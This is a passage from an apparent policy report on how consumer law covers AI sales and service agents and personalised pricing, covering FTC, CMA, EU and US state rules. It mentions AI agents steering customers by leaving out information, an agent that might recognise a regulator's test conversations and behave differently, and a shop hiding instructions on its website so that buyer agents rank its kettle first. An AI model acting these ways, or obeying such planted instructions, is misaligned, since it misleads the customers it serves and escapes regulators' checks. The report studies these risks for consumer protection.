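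No regulator appears to have penalised a business for what its sales or service agent told a customer. The CMA's first investigations under its new powers, in November 2025, concerned online pricing and sales tactics at eight firms, not AI agents. In August 2025 the FTC sued Air AI, which sold software meant to replace sales staff, but the complaint concerned the company's promises to the businesses that bought the software. Italy's competition authority opened a case in June 2025 against DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, for not warning users clearly enough that its chatbot could invent facts. The best-known ruling on a service chatbot, against Air Canada, came from a claim by a customer, Jake Moffatt.

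In December 2025, Instacart agreed to pay $60 million in refunds to settle several FTC allegations. One was that its self-service menu hid the refund option, leading customers with late or missing orders to think they could get only a credit. An AI service agent that offered credits and never mentioned refunds would have the same effect, so the FTC might treat it similarly.

Regulators are still mostly explaining how the law applies. The CMA's *Agentic AI and consumers* links to a joint statement of 30 October 2026 in which four UK regulators explain how existing rules cover personal AI agents. Wilson reports in *EU gives consumers right to talk to human instead of AI chatbot* that new EU rules will let shoppers ask to speak to a person. That should help someone whose refund an agent has refused, but not someone who doesn't realise that the agent has misled them.

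### Disclosure rules for personalised prices

Consumer law does not generally forbid a shop from charging two people different prices for the same item, but some reasons for doing so are illegal. For example, EU anti-discrimination rules restrict pricing by traits such as race and gender, according to Inside Privacy's *Digital Fairness Act Series*.

Since 2022, EU law has also required online sellers to say when they have personalised a price by automated means, but not whether the price went up or down. Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation* explains that EU data-protection law requires more openness about an automated decision only if it has a legal or similarly significant effect on the person. Being charged a few extra euros for headphones would probably not qualify.

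New York's disclosure law took effect in November 2025. A business that sets a price with an algorithm using a customer's personal data must display "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA" near the price. The state can seek up to $1,000 per violation. A voice agent that quoted such a price would presumably have to read the disclosure aloud.

The FTC proposed a federal policy on personalised pricing in August 2026. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said in the announcement that the agency has no authority to ban the practice in all circumstances, but that hiding it may break existing law. The draft says firms should disclose that a price is personalised, on what basis, and the kinds of data used when customers reasonably expect a uniform price, according to Morgan Lewis' *FTC proposes enforcement policy on personalized pricing, seeks public comment* (2026). FKKS's *FTC proposes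 policy statement on personalized pricing* adds that misstating the basis for a price could also be a violation.

The FTC draft's definition of personalized pricing seems to include prices based on what an agent learns by talking to a customer. Baker McKenzie's *FTC proposes enforcement framework for personalized pricing* (2026) explains that it covers prices based on inferences, such as how much a customer will pay or how likely they are to shop around. The public could comment on the draft until September. Even a final version would not be binding, so the FTC would still have to prove a breach of existing law in each case.

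### State and city bans

Several states and cities have gone beyond requiring disclosure. Smalley's *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide* (2026) lists New Jersey, Connecticut and Maryland as states that already ban "surveillance pricing", a common name for prices based on personal data. The bans differ in scope. New Jersey's covers groceries and applies to data that shops collect online or through cameras, sensors and biometric monitoring, according to MediaPost's *New Jersey Bans 'Surveillance Pricing' For Groceries* (2026). The state also barred new electronic shelf labels for a year, according to PYMNTS's *New Jersey Bans Surveillance Pricing and Freezes Digital Shelf Labels* (2026), although a shelf label shows the same price to everyone in the aisle.

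New York's legislature passed a statewide ban on surveillance pricing in June 2026 (Campbell, 2026, *NY lawmakers vote to ban ‘surveillance pricing,’ but digital price tags survive*), but Governor Kathy Hochul had not signed it by mid-November. On 12 November, the New York City Council voted 44–5 for a citywide ban. In *New York City Becomes the Latest City to Ban Surveillance Pricing*, EPIC, a privacy group that supported the city bill, urged the mayor to sign it.

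| Rule | Effect | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU notice | Online sellers must disclose automated personalised prices | In force since 2022 |
| New York State disclosure law | A fixed sentence next to the price | In force since November 2025 |
| New Jersey ban | No grocery prices based on personal data | Signed in July 2026 |
| Connecticut and Maryland bans | Similar to New Jersey's | Enacted |
| Seattle ban | Similar to New York City's | Signed in October 2026 |
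| New York City ban | Fines of up to $1,000 per violation | Passed on 12 November 2026, awaiting the mayor |
| New York State ban | No prices based on personal data | Passed in June 2026, unsigned in mid-November |
| California bill | Limits on using personal data and AI to set individual prices | Pending in August 2026 |
| FTC policy statement | Disclosure where buyers expect one price | Draft |
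| EU Digital Fairness Act | Limits on pricing for children and vulnerable people | Proposed on 11 November 2026 |

CBS News' *California lawmaker pushes to ban AI-powered surveillance pricing before legislative deadline* describes the California bill. California is not on Smalley's November list, which suggests that the bill had not become a ban by then.

Legislators have acted before anyone has shown how common the practice is. In July 2024 the FTC began a study of companies that supply pricing tools and advice. In January 2025 it reported early findings that these companies had at least 250 clients and could use details such as a shopper's location and mouse movements. The findings did not establish how many shops charged people differently as a result.

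On 28 October 2026 the FTC ordered nine companies, including Delta, Uber, Instacart and Walmart, to explain how they set prices, as part of a new study. They have 45 days to answer, so the replies are due around mid-December. The FTC has not accused them of breaking the law (James 2026, *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"*). Delta denied using or planning individual offers based on personal data, and JetBlue said that everyone has access to the same fares (Durbin 2026, *FTC orders Walmart, Delta and others*).

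### The EU's Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. It would keep the existing rules on misleading and aggressive selling and add new ones for online business. The Commission itself could fine firms up to 6% of worldwide turnover for the most widespread breaches, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026).

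The rule on personalised pricing would forbid prices based on profiling that are reasonably likely to cause harm, but only if the seller knows "with reasonable certainty" that the customer is a child or a vulnerable person. Sellers would not have to gather more data to find out. The rule would not protect an ordinary adult who pays more because of their browsing history.

The rule might affect agents that talk to customers more than ordinary websites. The proposal's general test for vulnerability includes a misfortune serious enough to impair someone's judgment. A customer might tell a travel company's chatbot that they need a flight because their mother has just died. If courts decide that a firm knows what customers tell its agent, the firm could not use that information to raise the fare. To avoid this restriction, a firm could instruct its agent not to ask personal questions, which would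 also protect the customer.

A ban on manipulative online interfaces could matter more, because it protects every consumer. The Commission could add specific tactics to the list of banned designs without passing a new law, so it could respond if agents developed new ways to steer people. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) cites the Commission's estimate that the measures together could prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers a year, including the value of lost time. How much of that would come from better conduct by AI agents is unknown.

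The Parliament and member states have not yet taken positions, and the rules would apply only a year after the final act came into force. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) leave open whether the Act would protect consumers well from AI agents and personalised prices.

### Threats to the American state laws

In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws it considered too burdensome. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, and Congress does not appear to have passed a statute that overrides the state pricing laws. Challenging them would also be awkward, since most restrict the use of personal data in pricing whether or not the seller uses AI, and Trump's own FTC wants firms to disclose the practice.

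The US Constitution's protection of free speech may be a bigger obstacle. A federal judge dismissed the National Retail Federation's challenge to New York's disclosure law in October 2025 because the disclosure it requires is a plain fact about the price. Broader warnings are at more legal risk. In November 2026, Governor Hochul vetoed a bill that would have required generative AI services to warn users about possible errors. Campbell (2026), in *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*, reports that she thought the bill might violate free-speech protections because it also covered art and fiction. A warning limited to an agent's statements about prices or refunds would avoid that objection.

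### Whether labels change what people buy

A customer who reads New York's disclosure learns that personal data affected the price, but not whether the price is high. If a shop charges one person $15 and another $30 for the same item, both see the same disclosure. People may also stop noticing it if it appears on everything. The FTC's draft calls for more useful information. For example, a customer who learned that a price was higher because they had searched for the item three times would have good reason to look elsewhere.

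The evidence on labels is discouraging. In the e-book experiment, more than half of readers still chose a sponsored book when the persuasive chatbot came with a warning and labels. Disclosure can even make advice worse. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, people estimated the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers, some of whom earned more if the estimate was too high. When those advisers had to reveal how they were paid, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised made worse estimates. An AI agent may not respond to disclosure as those advisers did, but its customers could also fail to discount its advice enough.

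None of these people saw a personalised price, so the results may not apply directly to New York's label. A price label gives a clearer warning than a note about sponsorship, and a customer can check the price at another shop. The FTC's announcement suggests that informed shoppers might use private browsing or avoid the seller, but private browsing would do little against an agent that works out a customer's budget from the conversation.

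A label could also work by embarrassing the seller. A supermarket might stop using personal data to set prices so that it doesn't have to display the label beside its products. That would protect even customers who never read labels, but experiments that measure only shoppers' reactions would miss this effect. New York's law has been in effect long enough for researchers to compare prices and sellers' practices before and after, but no published study appears to have done so.

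### Whether a ban would end discounts

Some buyers pay less because of personalised pricing, and a ban could take that saving away. For example, if a shop has to set one price and chooses £3, a poorer customer who will pay only £1.50 buys nothing. The ban protects nobody in this case, because a richer customer willing to pay £3 pays that with or without it.

In *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* (2023), Jean-Pierre Dubé and Sanjog Misra found evidence of this trade-off using a pricing experiment at ZipRecruiter, an online recruitment company. They estimated that over 60% of customers would be better off with personalised prices than with the most profitable single price. Customers as a whole would be worse off, because the rest would lose more than that majority gained. The customers in the study were businesses, so the figures are weak evidence about whether poor households would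 gain.

The bans are meant to preserve discounts. New York City's bill exempts genuine and transparent discounts and rewards, including loyalty programmes and reduced prices for students and veterans. If the poorer customer in the example is a student, the shop can still offer students the item for £1.50. But student status is only a rough sign of poverty, and someone on a low wage who doesn't belong to a qualifying group could lose the lower price.

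The exemption could also be a loophole. A shop could set a list price of £3 and have its agent offer a £1.50 coupon to customers who seem unwilling to pay that much. Customers would then pay the same as they would have under personalised pricing. Whether the ban works would depend on how strictly the city interprets "transparent". An agent could easily use coupons this way in private chats, but it would be hard to do so if anyone could see and claim them.

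Haggling raises a similar difficulty. A shopper who refuses a chatbot's first offer has revealed something about what they will pay, and a lower second offer uses that information. Legislators probably don't want to ban bargaining, but they may struggle to distinguish it from an agent's use of records of how each customer bargained last time. A ban on personalised prices also wouldn't stop an agent from recommending the more expensive flight to people who seem rich while charging everyone the same fare for each flight.

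### Proving harm that customers can't see

Everyone sees the same advertisement, so a regulator can prove its case by producing one copy. An agent may word each conversation differently, which lets the firm call any bad one an exception. The Hungarian ruling helps here, because one false answer is enough to prove a case in the EU. It helps less with steering, which may show up only as a pattern across many customers.

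A regulator could look for patterns by sending an agent test customers who differ in only one respect. By a standard sample-size calculation, it would need about 170 conversations with each kind of customer to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap as large as the one between rich and poor customers in the booking-assistant experiment. Software could hold these conversations in an afternoon. But the agent might recognise the test, and the firm might later change the agent's instructions, so the regulator would need to repeat the tests and have the power to demand the firm's real chat records.

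Most customers will not complain about a loss they don't know about, and the volunteers in Anthropic's Project Deal rated the weaker agent's deals just as fair as the stronger agent's. Heavy fines don't solve this problem. A $1,000 fine for a $3 overcharge would make overcharging unprofitable if New York City detected one case in 300, but the city might detect none if each shopper sees only their own price.

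Customers who do find out may still get nothing for themselves. In the UK, they can undo a purchase or reclaim part of the price after a misleading statement or aggressive selling, but not after a misleading omission. The agents in the experiments on steering rarely lied but often left out information, so their customers would mostly have to rely on the CMA to act.

### When both sides use agents

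Consumer law usually judges an offer by its effect on an ordinary person. If a shop's listing misleads a buyer agent and no person reads it before the purchase, it is unclear whose judgment counts. For example, a shop might hide instructions on its website for visiting agents to rank its kettle first. The shopper then ends up with a worse kettle without having seen a false statement. American law may handle this better through its rule on unfair practices than through its rule on deception, because a practice can be unfair without misleading anyone.

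BEUC, the umbrella group for European consumer organisations, warned in its *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026) that current rules assume that people make the decisions. It asked the EU to work out how those rules apply when AI makes or changes a contract. The Commission's proposal addresses AI agents that act for consumers, but it would still leave courts to decide many cases in which neither agent's owner knew what the agents had agreed.

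Most American states have a law under which two programs can form a valid contract even if no person reviewed it or knew about it. The same law lets a person undo some mistakes made while dealing with a business's program, such as ordering 100 kettles instead of 10, if the program gave no chance to correct the error. This protection is for mistakes made by people, so it may not help when the customer's own agent placed the order.

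European customers can usually return goods bought online within 14 days without giving a reason, so they don't have to prove which agent made the mistake or that the seller misled it. The right doesn't cover flights or hotel bookings for fixed dates, which are among the purchases people are most likely to leave to an agent.
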